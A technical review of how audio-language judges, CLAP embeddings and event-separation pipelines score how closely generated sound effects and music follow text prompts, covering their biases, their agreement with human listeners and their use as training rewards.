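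Li and colleagues used the judge as a reward for speech, but their paper does not test it as a reward for sound effects or music. They trained DiTAR, a speech generator, with GRPO to follow descriptions of voice and style. The reward rose steadily, and both human listeners and Gemini preferred the trained generator to the original.

A smaller, downloadable version builds on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, has an Apache 2.0 licence and needs a separate language model to write the criteria, according to its model card, Hugging Face's *AnyAudio Judge 7B* (2026). The accuracy figures above are for the 30-billion-parameter judge, so anyone using the smaller one would need to measure its accuracy separately.

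### Accepting sounds that are not there

A judge that says "yes" to everything is useless. Kuan and Lee (2024) tested for this in *Can Large Audio-Language Models Truly Hear?* with pairs of clips that were identical except that one had an extra sound, such as a cough. They asked whether each clip contained that sound, so the right answer was "yes" for one clip and "no" for the other. Guessing would get both right a quarter of the time. The last column shows results when the judge had to describe the clip before answering.

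| Judge | Share of "yes" answers | Absent sounds correctly rejected | Both clips right | Both right, describing first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio-Instruct | 92.2% | 11.5% | 3.8% | 25.2% |
| SALMONN-13B | 86.0% | 23.5% | 7.3% | 22.0% |
| GAMA | 67.5% | 44.7% | 10.1% | 20.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.0% | 96.6% | 2.2% | 2.3% |
| Separate captioner and text model | 12.5% | 97.6% | 16.3% | Not tested |

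The open models accepted almost every sound, while Gemini and the caption-based pipeline rejected almost all of them. The pipeline's errors are consistent with its reliance on captions, because a text model will deny any sound that the caption omits. The results were even worse on event order. Qwen2-Audio-Instruct answered "yes" 99.4 per cent of the time and got both clips right in 0.4 per cent of pairs. When Kuan and Lee replaced the audio with silence, models still described sounds, in one case a car door closing nearby.

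These models are now old, and the exact figures are of little use for judging current ones, but the tendency to agree has lasted. Lin and colleagues give examples from Qwen2.5-Omni-7B in which the explanation repeats the prompt instead of describing the clip. One prompt asked for a loud motor that picks up speed, cuts out and slowly stops. The clip was a steady drone, which listeners rated 2.1 out of 5, but the judge described a motor slowing and stopping and gave it 4.50. It also gave 4.50 to a clip of ducks without the wind and splashes in the prompt, and to a clip of a chirping insect without the single opening chirp requested. The judge's instructions allowed ratings to two decimal places, so a finer scale does not necessarily produce finer ratings.

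This seems at odds with AQAScore's 98.7 per cent on BRACE's invented sounds. The likely explanation is that BRACE pairs each false caption with a true one. A judge can score the true caption higher and still accept the false one when it appears alone. For the same reason, a bias towards "yes" matters less when the reward is the probability of "yes" rather than the answer itself. If a judge asked about thunder gives "yes" a probability of 0.97 for a clip with thunder and 0.88 for one without, it answers "yes" to both but still ranks them correctly.

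Describing the clip first helped most of the 2024 models, but Kuan and colleagues found no noticeable improvement when they asked newer judges to give brief reasons with their ratings and choices.

### Answering from the text

A judge can also answer without using the audio. It may rate "birds sing in a forest" highly just because the description is plausible. *All That Glitters Is Not Audio* (2026) proposes measuring this on benchmarks by running the model once with the audio and once without, then dividing the second accuracy by the first. The result is the text-prior rate, which is 0.75 for a model that scores 60 per cent with audio and 45 per cent without. The paper omits the audio input instead of substituting silence, because a silent sound file may itself affect the answer.

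*Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation* (2026) notes that several audio-language models keep much of their score without audio. It also describes judges that follow a reference answer even when it is wrong. The prompt may sway judges in a similar way in text-to-audio scoring, as the motor example suggests.

A judge that relied on the text alone would give every clip for one prompt the same score, which would make the reward useless for comparing those clips but would not favour worse ones. Comparing clips across prompts is riskier, because a plausible prompt could outscore an unusual one whatever the generator produced. A developer can test whether the judge relies on the text by pairing each prompt with clips made for other prompts. If the scores barely fall, the judge is using little of the audio.

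### Presentation order and wording

When a judge is asked to pick the better of two clips, its answer can also depend on which clip comes first. *ParaPairAudioBench* (2026) measured this effect on speech by presenting each pair in both orders. SpeechJudge, a model trained to compare the naturalness of speech, was on average 29.4 percentage points more accurate when the correct clip came second. Qwen2.5-Omni favoured the first clip on all five criteria. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most consistent of the models tested.

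Joining two clips into one file can make a model's judgments less accurate. *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts* cites a finding from *AudioJudge* (2025) that models trained on single clips rely on position when they receive two clips in one recording. This may partly explain why Qwen2.5-Omni-7B got 61.0 per cent of RELATE pairs right when it chose between clips directly, but 77.6 per cent when it scored each clip separately.

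*AudioJudge* also found that when people had rated two spoken replies as equal, every judge tended to choose the longer one. This bias hardly changed the ranking of whole systems, where the correlation with human judgments stayed above 0.9, because it mainly affected close comparisons. But a reward has to make many close comparisons, since clips from one generator for the same prompt are often similar. None of these studies tested whether judges of general sound also prefer longer or busier clips.

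Scoring clips one at a time avoids order effects. A developer who needs direct comparisons can run the judge on each pair in both orders and keep only the pairs where it picks the same clip both times, which doubles the number of judge calls.

The score still depends on how the question is worded. Kuan and colleagues tried nine versions of the AQAScore question with essentially the same meaning. With Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the correlation ranged from 0.516 to 0.565 on RELATE and from 0.556 to 0.602 on PAM. The chat version of Audio Flamingo 3 was much less stable, with correlations from 0.297 to 0.477 on PAM. Quotation marks around the prompt made almost no difference to AQAScore. In Kuan and Lee's 2024 tests, however, quotation marks around the sound's name raised the rate at which Qwen2-Audio-Instruct rejected absent sounds from 11.5 to 34.3 per cent, and changing "Is there" to "Isn't there"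 raised GAMA's rate from 44.7 to 76.9 per cent.

A developer should therefore use rated clips to choose the question's wording before training and then keep it fixed, since changing it mid-run would change the reward. In *Improving Text-to-Audio Instruction Following*, Kuan and colleagues test candidate judges on clips with known contents before using their feedback. They check event presence on AudioCaps and event order on CompA, AudioTime and recordings that join two, three or four ESC-50 sounds. The joined recordings can show how quickly a judge's accuracy on event order falls as the number of events grows.

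## Scoring each requested event and its order

A single score for a whole prompt can hide a missing event or a wrong order, and both mistakes are common. BATON reports that an event was missing in 28.4 per cent of clips for two-event prompts, and that the order was wrong in 59.4 per cent of clips for three-event prompts. AnyAudio-Judge scores such failures under separate criteria but then averages the scores. The methods in this section score order separately. A language model lists the requested events, another model checks the clip for each one, and a formula compares the order in the clip with the order in the prompt.

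The list also has to record how the events relate. *TTA-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for text-to-audio generators, prompts a language model to count the events, name them and label their relation as sequential, parallel or complex (a mix of the two). "A dog barks, then a car starts" is sequential. "A dog barks while rain falls, then a car starts" is complex, and a fair score should not depend on whether the dog or the rain comes first.

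### Separating the clip into one track per event

Wang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *T2A-Feedback*, built a pipeline that works in four steps:

1. A language model splits the prompt into short event descriptions.
2. A separation model, which extracts whatever sound a text describes, produces one audio track per event.
3. CLAP computes the similarity between each description and its track.
4. A volume measurement on each track determines when the event starts and ends.

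The event occurrence score is the lowest of the events' CLAP similarities. Suppose the three events in one clip score 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, and those in another score 0.30 each. Averaging would favour the first clip, 0.33 to 0.30, even though one of its events is probably missing. Taking the lowest score favours the second clip. The drawback is that improving any event other than the weakest doesn't raise the score.

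For the event sequence score, the pipeline scales the volume to a range from 0 to 1 and treats an event as present while the volume exceeds 0.3. It then compares the order of the starting times with the order in the prompt, using Kendall's coefficient. With $n$ events, $C$ pairs in the requested order and $D$ pairs in the opposite order,

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Wang and colleagues write the denominator as $n(n-1)$, which is correct only if $C$ and $D$ count each pair twice. Counting each pair once with this formula gives a maximum of 0.5 instead of 1.

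### How one stage's error reaches the next

A clip for "a dog barks, then a car starts" might have a faint bark at second 1 and a loud engine at second 4. Separation is imperfect, so some of the engine sound leaks into the dog's track. If the leaked engine is five times as loud as the bark, the scaled bark reaches only 0.2, below the threshold. The pipeline then places the dog at second 4, together with the car, and the order score is wrong. CLAP also compares "a dog barks" with a track that is mostly engine, which lowers the occurrence score.

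A missing event causes a different problem. If the clip contains no bark, the dog's track holds only residue. Scaling each track to its own loudest moment would raise the residue's peak to 1 and give the absent bark a starting time. The published description includes no step that would keep the order score from using that time.

Mistakes in splitting the prompt are worse for training than separation errors, because they affect every clip for that prompt in the same way. If the language model leaves out the car, no clip loses points for lacking it. If it puts the car first in "a car starts after a dog barks", the order score always favours clips with the events in the wrong order. Separation errors vary from clip to clip, so some of them will cancel out over a large dataset.

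### How well the pipeline agrees with people

To test the occurrence score, Wang and colleagues added a random event to true captions and checked whether the original caption scored higher than the altered one. The original scored higher for 90.9 per cent of AudioCaps clips, compared with 77.5 per cent when CLAP scored the whole caption. Using the average similarity instead of the lowest gave 89.3 per cent.

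This test favors the lowest-score rule because adding an event to a list can lower the minimum score but can't raise it. If the language model splits the rest of the caption the same way, the false caption can tie with the true one but never beat it, and the paper does not state how it counts ties. The test also compares captions, whereas a reward has to rank clips.

The order test used 450 clips with two events and 200 with three, each paired with its true caption and a caption with the events reversed. Random guessing would score 50 per cent. For the last column, people judged the order of events in 100 generated clips.

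| Method | Two events | Three events | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAP on the whole caption | 49.6% | 53.7% | Not reported |
| Detector used by the PicoAudio project | 71.6% | 51.3% | 0.30 |
| Separation pipeline | 79.1% | 57.6% | 0.52 |

The pipeline is clearly useful for clips with two events, but for clips with three it is only about two standard errors above guessing. The drop is surprisingly large because a three-event clip passes if at least two of its three pairs are in the right order. If the pipeline ordered each pair as reliably as it does in two-event clips, and its errors were independent, it would pass about 89 per cent of three-event clips. Separation or timing must therefore get much worse when there is a third sound. Changing the volume threshold to 0.1 or 0.5 didn't help.

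### The preference dataset and what training on it achieved

Wang and colleagues used the pipeline to rank 249,762 clips for 41,627 captions. Most of the captions come from AudioCaps, and a language model wrote another 3,769 that describe several events in an explicit order. Three generators (Make-an-Audio 2, AudioLDM 2 and Tango 2) each made two clips per caption.

The final ranking combines scores for occurrence, order and acoustic quality, the last of which comes from a predictor trained on human ratings. A clip that follows the prompt less closely can therefore be preferred over one that follows it more closely, because it sounds better. Order probably has little influence on many of the pairs, because most captions have only one or two events.

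They then trained Make-an-Audio 2 with DPO on this dataset and, for comparison, on Audio-Alpaca, the preference data used to train Tango 2. They tested the models on T2A-EpicBench, a set of 100 story-like prompts averaging 55 words and 4.2 events. Two people compared each trained model's clips with the original model's. The table shows how often each trained model won.

| | Trained on Audio-Alpaca | Trained on T2A-Feedback |
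|---|---|---|
| Event occurrence, people | 65% | 68% |
| Event order, people | 64% | 62% |
| Acoustic quality, people | 59% | 68% |
| Event order, pipeline's own score | 52% | 64% |

The pipeline's scores give its own dataset a 12-point lead on order, but human listeners heard no advantage. With 100 prompts, the standard error on each human win rate is three to five points, so the small differences in occurrence and order mean little. The clearest human preference is for better acoustic quality. The new dataset may well improve prompt adherence over the original generator, but there is no good evidence that its event-by-event scores improve adherence more than the simpler data does.

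### Better separators, and detectors instead of separators

Newer components have not solved these problems. Suzuki, Tokura and colleagues (2026), in *ELSA*, use GPT-5.2 to list the events, Meta's SAM Audio to separate them and Human-CLAP to compare each description with every track. The event-level score $\hat{y}_f$ is high when each description matches one track much better than the rest. ELSA combines it with the similarity $\hat{y}_c$ of the whole prompt and clip:

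$$\hat{y} = 0.4^{M}\,\hat{y}_c + (1-0.4^{M})\,\hat{y}_f$$

$M$ is the number of events, so the whole-prompt similarity has a weight of 0.16 for two events and 0.064 for three. A single event has no other track to compare with, so the event-level part is zero at best and the score reduces to 0.4 times the ordinary similarity. This doesn't affect the ranking of clips for one prompt, but it makes scores hard to compare across prompts.

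The choice of embedding mattered more than the choice of separator, since a cleaner track is of limited use if the model that scores it matches sounds and words poorly. On clips for Clotho captions, Spearman correlations with listeners' judgments ranged from 0.365 to 0.439 across three separators. With SAM Audio as the separator, replacing Human-CLAP with Microsoft CLAP lowered the correlation from 0.398 to 0.264.

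Whether ELSA improves on plain CLAP depends on who runs the baseline. On RELATE, Suzuki and colleagues report 0.379 for ELSA and 0.183 for LAION-CLAP. Lin and colleagues report nearly the same score for ELSA, 0.377, but 0.411 for LAION-CLAP. In their tests, ELSA also scored lower than LAION-CLAP on XACLE and PAM, and higher only on Clotho. The large gain in the original paper seems to come mostly from an unusually low baseline score.

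ELSA also has no step that compares the order of events. RELATE has separate listener ratings for event inclusion and event order, and Kanamori and colleagues told listeners to ignore order when rating inclusion. ELSA's Kendall correlation was 0.267 with the inclusion ratings and only 0.139 with the order ratings.

A sound-event detector avoids the need for separation. *RiTTA* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses a detector that returns a class, a confidence and start and end times for each event it finds. The evaluation first checks whether the requested events are present, then examines the relation between them. The timing comes directly from the detector, so leakage between tracks cannot distort it. But the benchmark covers only 25 kinds of sound, such as a doorbell or a cat meowing. Scoring more specific prompts, such as a car that fails to start, requires a model that accepts free text.

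### Asking a judge about each event

An audio-language model accepts free text and needs no separate tracks. In *Improving Text-to-Audio Instruction Following*, Kuan and colleagues give it the clip and the prompt and ask which of the requested events are present and in what order they occur. With $y_i = 1$ if the judge finds event $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, the presence and order scores are

$$s_{\text{exist}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i, \qquad s_{\text{order}} = \tau(\hat{\pi},\pi)$$

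where $N$ is the number of requested events, $\hat{\pi}$ is the order that the judge reports and $\pi$ is the order in the prompt. By contrast, *Resonate* (2026) trains a generator on the probability of "yes" to one question about the whole prompt, as in AQAScore.

Suppose the prompt is "a dog barks, then a car starts, then a horn sounds", and the clip has the dog, then the horn, then the car. All three events are there, so the presence score is 1. The dog comes before both other sounds, as requested, but the car and the horn are reversed. Two pairs are in the right order and one is not, so $\tau = (2-1)/3 = 0.33$.

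To build preference pairs, Kuan and colleagues generate several clips per prompt and accept only those with a score of 1 on both measures. They pair an accepted clip with one that has a missing event or the wrong order:

| Clip | Presence | Order | Use in a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, car, horn | 1 | 1 | Accepted |
| Dog, horn, car | 1 | 0.33 | Rejected for order |
| Horn, car, dog | 1 | −1 | Rejected for order |
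| Dog, car | 0.67 | Not scored | Rejected for a missing event |

The presence score is an average because that is finer than pass or fail, but these rules use only whether it equals 1. A clip with one small swap and a clip in reverse order count equally as failures. Extra sounds don't count, so a clip could still be accepted if a man shouted over all three events.

The rules also exclude prompts with no perfect clip, which are the ones where the generator most needs to improve. Before training, the generator in this study satisfied four-event prompts 7.6 per cent of the time. At that rate, generating ten clips per prompt would produce at least one perfect clip for about 55 per cent of prompts, or fewer if some prompts are much harder than others.

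If the prompt asks for two sounds together and then a third, only two of the three pairs have a required order. The formula above gives a perfect clip only 0.67, and the rules would reject it. A version of Kendall's coefficient that corrects for ties gives 1. The paper states that its method supports such partial orders but doesn't specify which version of the coefficient it uses, so a developer who reimplements it should check this case.

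### How reliable the judge is

Kuan and colleagues used the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Omni as the reward and the 7-billion version to evaluate the trained generators. The table shows how both versions did on the recordings with known contents, including the joined ESC-50 sounds.

| Recordings | 3B: finds all events | 3B: exact order, if it finds all | 3B: both right | 7B: both right |
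|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioCaps | 73.6% | 76.7% | 45.7% | 51.8% |
| CompA | 65.8% | 88.1% | 58.0% | 64.7% |
| Two joined sounds | 86.5% | 99.0% | 85.3% | 89.1% |
| Three joined sounds | 78.2% | 84.7% | 66.2% | 77.5% |
| Four joined sounds | 69.3% | 62.3% | 43.2% | 57.6% |

When the reward judge detects all four events in a recording, it gets their exact order right only 62.3 per cent of the time. It would accept just 43.2 per cent of the four-event recordings, although all of them are correct. In training, a correct clip that the judge rejects can be labelled the worse clip in a preference pair. This does limited damage if the accepted clip is also correct, because the pair is then mostly noise, but it does more if the accepted clip is wrong.

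These tests provide little information about how often the judge accepts wrong clips. The presence questions seem to concern only sounds that are in the recordings, so a judge that always answered "yes" would score 100 per cent. This gap is serious because audio-language models tend to agree with the prompt. One precaution is to include an instruction not to pass an event merely because the caption mentions it, as in the evaluation prompt from *Audio-Oscar* (2026), which describes a system for generating complex audio scenes.

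The comparison with people is more informative, because it used 150 generated clips, some of which lacked requested events. Three annotators marked each requested event as present or absent and, when they found all the events, recorded their order. The judge agreed with the majority on 89.8 per cent of the events and 93.5 per cent of the orders. Its presence scores had a correlation of 0.85 with people's scores. A judge that always answered "yes" might also reach a high agreement rate if most events were present, but its scores would not vary with people's.

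The order figure covers only clips with every requested event, and the paper does not report how many there were. It also does not specify which Qwen model was compared with people. It was presumably the 7B evaluator. If so, it is unknown how well the weaker 3B judge, which chose the training pairs, agrees with people.

### Training on the judge's pairs

Kuan and colleagues trained the base version of TangoFlux, an open text-to-audio generator, on 60,000 prompts and their candidate clips. Some prompts were AudioCaps captions describing several events, and others came from templates such as "It starts with the sound of A, shifts to B, and ends with C". For the main comparison, they ranked clips by CLAP score instead and paired the highest-scoring clip with the lowest.

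The paper also introduces a benchmark, S3Bench (Sound Scene Story Benchmark), to test prompts that read more like a story. It has 1,200 prompts: 300 with two events, 500 with three, 200 with four and 200 with overlapping events. A language model wrote them from lists of sounds, and none of the prompts appeared in training.

The table shows joint accuracy, the share of clips that the 7B judge passes on both presence and order.

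| Training data | AudioCaps | Two events | Three events | Four events | S3Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 67.1% | 72.0% | 32.8% | 7.6% | 35.3% |
| BATON's human labels | 69.1% | 72.7% | 34.5% | 8.3% | 35.5% |
| Pairs ranked by CLAP | 68.3% | 76.7% | 37.3% | 10.2% | 41.3% |
| Audio-Alpaca | 68.8% | 78.5% | 40.9% | 11.7% | 44.1% |
| Pairs ranked by the judge's captions | 68.0% | 74.6% | 37.9% | 9.5% | 40.8% |
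| Judge's accepted clips only | 67.1% | 78.9% | 37.1% | 10.1% | 43.2% |
| Judge's accepted and rejected clips | 71.0% | 85.5% | 55.0% | 18.4% | 49.9% |

On three-event prompts, joint accuracy rose from 32.8 to 37.3 per cent with CLAP's pairs and to 55.0 per cent with the judge's. CLAP's pairs raised the share of clips containing all three events from 48.3 to 54.4 per cent. Among these complete clips, the share with the events in the right order rose only from 67.9 to 68.6 per cent, as one would expect from a score that is barely sensitive to order. The judge's pairs raised the share of complete clips to 69.1 per cent and the share of those in the right order to 79.6 per cent. More of the judge's gain in joint accuracy came from presence than from order. With the order rate unchanged, the increase in complete clips alone would have brought joint accuracy to 47 per cent.

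Using the same kind of model to describe each clip and then comparing the description with the prompt worked about as well as CLAP, so the advantage comes from asking about individual events, not just from using an audio-language model. Rejected clips also help, since ordinary fine-tuning on the accepted clips alone reached only 37.1 per cent on three events and made the generated audio less like real recordings.

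BATON's poor result does not show that human labels are less useful than a judge's, because its clips came from Tango, while the judge's pairs were TangoFlux's own clips and could target that model's mistakes. The CLAP comparison is fairer, since it also used TangoFlux's clips, but the selection rule changed along with the scorer. CLAP's pairs always include the highest-scoring clip, even if it is wrong, while the judge's rules drop a prompt if no clip passes. Dropping those prompts may account for some of the judge's advantage. The released version of TangoFlux, already trained with CLAP rankings, is also a stronger competitor than the CLAP run in the table. It reached 40.0 per cent on three events and 45.4 per cent on S3Bench, and against it the judge's lead on story-like prompts shrinks to 4.5 points.

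Order scores are hard to compare across generators because the evaluator scores order only when it judges all the events to be present. If a generator produces all the events for more of the difficult prompts, more difficult clips are scored for order, and its order score can fall. The released TangoFlux scores lower on order than the base model on three-event prompts, 65.2 against 67.9 per cent, yet it satisfies more prompts overall. Joint accuracy avoids this problem because it counts every clip.

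Another problem is that the reward and the evaluator belong to the same model family. Kuan and colleagues used two sizes of Qwen2.5-Omni so that the model choosing the pairs would not also grade the result. But models from one family probably share some training data and mistakes. If both sizes mistake a certain hiss for rain, training can teach the generator to produce that hiss, and the evaluator will score it as an improvement.

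On AudioCaps, the 7B judge passed 71.0 per cent of the trained generator's clips, but only 51.8 per cent of the real recordings in the validation test. If both tests used the same captions, the judge passes the generator's clips more often than the recordings those captions describe. Real recordings have background noise and overlapping sounds, so the judge may be rewarding clearly separated events as well as correct ones.

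The listening test is therefore the most important result in the paper. Three people rated 50 clips for AudioCaps and S3Bench prompts on a scale from 1 to 5. Average relevance was 3.39 for the base model, 3.55 after training on CLAP's pairs and 4.28 after training on the judge's. Sound quality stayed about the same, at 3.38, 3.32 and 3.39. The test is small, and the paper gives no margins of error. Still, the 0.73-point gap in relevance between the two trained models is large, and the listeners do not share the judge's mistakes. The improvement does not show in the CLAP score, which on AudioCaps was 0.379 after training on CLAP's pairs and 0.375 after training on the judge's.

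Kuan and colleagues also repeated the training for five rounds. When the updated generator made new clips for the judge in each round, presence, order and joint accuracy kept rising, though the gains levelled off after three or four rounds. When they instead reused the pairs from the first round, joint accuracy fell after the second round and the Fréchet audio distance rose sharply. This distance measures how far the statistics of generated clips are from those of real recordings.

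## Judging style, instruments and other musical requests

The prompt "a melancholy jazz ballad in D minor at 70 beats per minute, with muted trumpet over brushed drums" combines requests of different kinds. Software can measure the tempo, estimate the key and check for a trumpet. No measurement can settle whether the piece is melancholy, or where a jazz ballad ends and easy listening begins. Very different clips can also satisfy the same prompt. Cideron and colleagues give the example of "upbeat workout music", which could mean a retro guitar solo or a technopop beat.

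Some evaluations split the work along these lines. *A Survey of Generative Categories and Techniques in Multimodal Generative Models* (2025) describes one that checked tempo and meter with rule-based software and had 12 listeners judge emotion and genre. More often, listeners give one rating for everything. The listening test in *Training-Efficient Text-to-Music Generation with State-Space Modeling* (2026), for example, has a single question about how well the music matches the prompt, which covers tempo, instrumentation, mood and style. A score that agrees with such ratings may measure the match in instruments well and the match in mood poorly, or the reverse.

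Even measurable requests need some interpretation. A beat tracker may report 140 beats per minute for a piece that a listener would count at 70, and a request for "slow" music does not specify a tempo.

### What listeners rated

The main collections of ratings for generated music do not all measure text relevance. *MusicEval* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had conservatory teachers and students rate single clips. *CMI-RewardBench* (Ma, Xia and colleagues, 2026) collected choices between two clips in a dataset called CMI-Pref. *Aligning Text-to-Music Evaluation with Human Preferences* (Huang, Novack and colleagues, 2025) also collected choices between clips, in a dataset called MusicPrefs, but did not show raters the prompts, so those choices do not measure text relevance.

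| | MusicEval | CMI-Pref | MusicPrefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 2,748 clips from 31 models | 4,027 pairs from 23 models, 500 of them for testing | 2,520 pairs from 7 models |
| Raters | 14 experts, five per clip | 31 annotators | Amazon Mechanical Turk workers |
| Text relevance | Match with the prompt, 1 to 5 | Which clip follows the prompt better | Not rated |
| Musical quality | Overall impression, 1 to 5 | Which clip is the better music | Separate choices for fidelity and musicality |

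Huang, Novack and colleagues ranked the seven models in MusicPrefs by CLAP score and by listeners' preferences, and Kendall's coefficient between the two rankings was only 0.10. MusicLDM had the highest CLAP score but came fourth with listeners. They write that they expected no correlation. The result shows that the CLAP score is a poor measure of which model makes the better music, but it is not evidence about adherence to the prompt, though it is easy to misread that way.

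The other two datasets measure relevance, but people agree on it only moderately. When three annotators judged the 500 CMI-Pref test pairs again, they matched the original choice on relevance 75.0 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In MusicEval, the correlation between one expert's relevance ratings and the average of the others' is 0.33 among clips from the same model. We can't expect an automatic score to correlate much better than that with one person's ratings, though it could correlate better with an average of several people's.

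MusicEval's prompts cover only pop and classical music, because Liu and colleagues expected most professional raters to know these genres best. Its agreement figures may therefore be too high for metal or hip-hop. CMI-Pref covers more genres, but its annotators often decided before a clip had finished. The median listening time was 13.5 seconds per clip, while half of the clips last 30 seconds or more. Annotators could easily have missed an instrument that should enter late.

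### CLAP, MuQ-MuLan and judges against those ratings

*MusicLM* measures adherence to the prompt with MuLan cycle consistency, which is the average MuLan score. This check is not independent, because the generator also uses MuLan to encode its prompts. MuLan's weights have not been released, so the closest evidence on agreement with listeners is for Tencent's MuQ-MuLan, which Ma and colleagues tested alongside CLAP and several audio-language models.

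The two tests of relevance are the music part of PAM, which has 500 clips for 100 prompts and a relevance rating for each clip, and the CMI-Pref test set, where the scorer has to pick the clip that the annotator preferred. The table leaves out the half of the CMI-Pref pairs whose prompts include reference audio, because the embeddings were not tested on them.

| Scorer | PAM music, Spearman | CMI-Pref pairs correct, text prompts | CMI-Pref pairs correct, text and lyrics |
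|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-CLAP, default checkpoint | 0.452 | 60.8% | 64.0% |
| LAION-CLAP, music checkpoint | 0.288 | 67.2% | 73.6% |
| MuQ-MuLan | 0.474 | 64.8% | 68.0% |
| CLaMP 3 | 0.301 | 63.2% | 62.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.208 | 31.2% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0.591 | 67.2% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.418 | 71.2% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.537 | 67.2% | 60.8% |
| CMI-RM, fine-tuned on CMI-Pref | 0.524 | 64.8% | 72.8% |

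CLaMP 3 is another contrastive model that also handles sheet music. Ma and colleagues built the reward model CMI-RM on MuQ-MuLan's frozen encoders and trained it first on 110,000 pairs labelled by Qwen3-Omni, then on human choices. Qwen2.5-Omni's results below 50 per cent probably come from answers in the wrong format, a problem the paper reports for the older Qwen2-Audio.

Each CMI-Pref column has 125 pairs, so every percentage has a standard error of about four points and most of the differences mean little. The results broadly resemble those for sound effects. Qwen3-Omni agrees best with the pooled PAM ratings, but the audio-language models have no clear advantage over an embedding when choosing between two clips for one prompt. Across both columns, the music checkpoint of LAION-CLAP gets 70.4 per cent of pairs right, Gemini 2.5 Pro 67.2 and Qwen3-Omni 63.6. Training on human choices does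 not help here either, as CMI-RM clearly beats the judges only when the prompt includes reference audio.

Which CLAP checkpoint works better depends on the benchmark, since the default one does better on PAM and the music one on CMI-Pref. *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies* (Grötschla, Solak and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test, with 15,000 comparisons by 2,500 participants across 12 music generators. Among the metrics tested, the music checkpoint came closest to listeners' choices on text relevance. *MR-FlowDPO* (2025) uses the same checkpoint as its text reward to capture musical elements such as genre. Best-of-N selection and preference pairs also compare clips for one prompt, so the music checkpoint is the better first choice for them.

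### How much of the agreement is about relevance

All these figures are less impressive given how often the more relevant clip is also judged the better music. In CMI-Pref, annotators were told to judge relevance and quality separately, yet they preferred the same clip for both in 82.2 per cent of pairs. A scorer that measures only quality will therefore often pick the more relevant clip.

It is possible to estimate how often. The best of the ready-made quality predictors that Ma and colleagues tested never receives the prompt and matches annotators' choices on quality 73.8 per cent of the time. If its mistakes are unrelated to whether the two choices agree, it should match their choices on relevance in

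$$0.738 \times 0.822 + 0.262 \times 0.178 = 0.65$$

of pairs. That is about as good as MuQ-MuLan and better than default CLAP. The comparison in the paper includes no such baseline, so it is unclear how much of the embeddings' accuracy comes from matching the text. The 718 pairs on which the two choices differ would make a much better test, because a scorer cannot get those right by preferring the better music.

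MusicEval has the same problem. Experts' ratings for relevance and quality correlate at 0.74 among clips from one model. Liu and colleagues trained a small predictor on CLAP features, and it reached a Spearman correlation of 0.443 for relevance and 0.633 for quality. They describe CLAP only as an audio feature extractor and don't say whether the relevance predictor also receives the prompt. If it doesn't, the 0.443 can only reflect how the clips sound, not how well they match the prompt. Ma and colleagues left MusicEval's relevance ratings out of their benchmark because they found mismatches among the audio files, filenames and prompts.

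Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to separate relevance from musicality using *TuneJury*, a reward model that predicts listeners' overall preference with or without a prompt. They subtracted the score without the prompt from the score with it, but the difference did not recover relevance. They then trained a small network on about 900 clips with relevance ratings and tested it on the part of those ratings that could not be linearly predicted from musicality. It reached a correlation of 0.444, and performance was still improving with more data when they had used all the labelled clips. Relevance can therefore be learned separately, but this requires relevance labels. Even with such labels, CMI-RM's scores for relevance and musicality correlate at 0.853.

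The embeddings seem unable to capture which property or role a caption gives to which instrument. In *Don't CLAP*, Cheng and Lerch (2026) took captions of real recordings and swapped one property between two instruments, for example changing "distorted guitar and clean bass" to "clean guitar and distorted bass". They also swapped which instrument leads and which accompanies, and which appears first. None of the four contrastive music-text models they tested could reliably tell the true caption from the altered one. This matches the results on attribute binding for general sound, so specialising in music does not remove the weakness.

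### Four probes of music judges

A judge's correlation with experts does not show whether it is responding to the music, the prompt or how the question is asked. In *What Do Audio-Language Judges of Generated Music Listen For?*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) designed four probes to find out and ran them on all 2,748 MusicEval clips or samples of them. They tested Qwen2-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni, Audio Flamingo 3, its music-focused relative Music Flamingo, and the larger Qwen3-Omni.

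Each judge rated clips from 1 to 5, for relevance and for quality in separate runs. The score was the average of the five ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. On 300 clips, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski compared this method with AQAScore's yes-or-no question, which the tests on sound effects had not done. For relevance, the probability of "yes" agreed better with experts for all four smaller judges (for Qwen2.5-Omni, 0.30 against 0.16). For Qwen3-Omni, the rating agreed better, at 0.38 against 0.33. The simpler question itself therefore seems to help smaller models.

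The first probe removes the audio and leaves the instruction unchanged. Some prompts get higher ratings than others whichever model answers them, so the control measures how well the prompt alone predicts a clip's rating. It predicts each rating from the experts' ratings of other models' clips for the same prompt, which is possible because 25 of the 31 models share the same 100 prompts. These predictions correlate with the experts' actual ratings at 0.19 for relevance and 0.08 for quality. Without audio, the judges' correlations were only 0.02 to 0.07 for relevance, clearly below the control, and 0.01 to 0.07 for quality, where none differed reliably from the control. The judges' agreement with experts therefore does not come from guessing which prompts are easy.

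However, the same control makes the results with audio look weak. Among clips from a single model, the prompt alone predicts relevance with a correlation of 0.28. Four of the five judges had lower correlations even when given the music. Only Qwen3-Omni did better, at 0.34, which matched how well a single expert agreed with the others.

The second probe is the most useful for someone choosing a reward, because it changes the clip and keeps the prompt. The judge receives another model's clip for the same prompt, of nearly the same length. The control is a regression on the expert ratings $e$ of both clips, with all quantities standardised:

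$$\text{score} = \beta_{\text{played}}\,e_{\text{played}} + \beta_{\text{replaced}}\,e_{\text{replaced}} + \text{error}$$

A judge that responds to the music should have a positive coefficient for the clip it was played and a coefficient near zero for the one it replaced. If the judge relied on the prompt, which both clips share, the two coefficients would be about equal. Over 2,327 swaps, all five judges' relevance ratings followed the played clip, and the replaced clip had no positive effect. Only Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen3-Omni gave quality ratings that reliably followed the played clip more than the replaced one.

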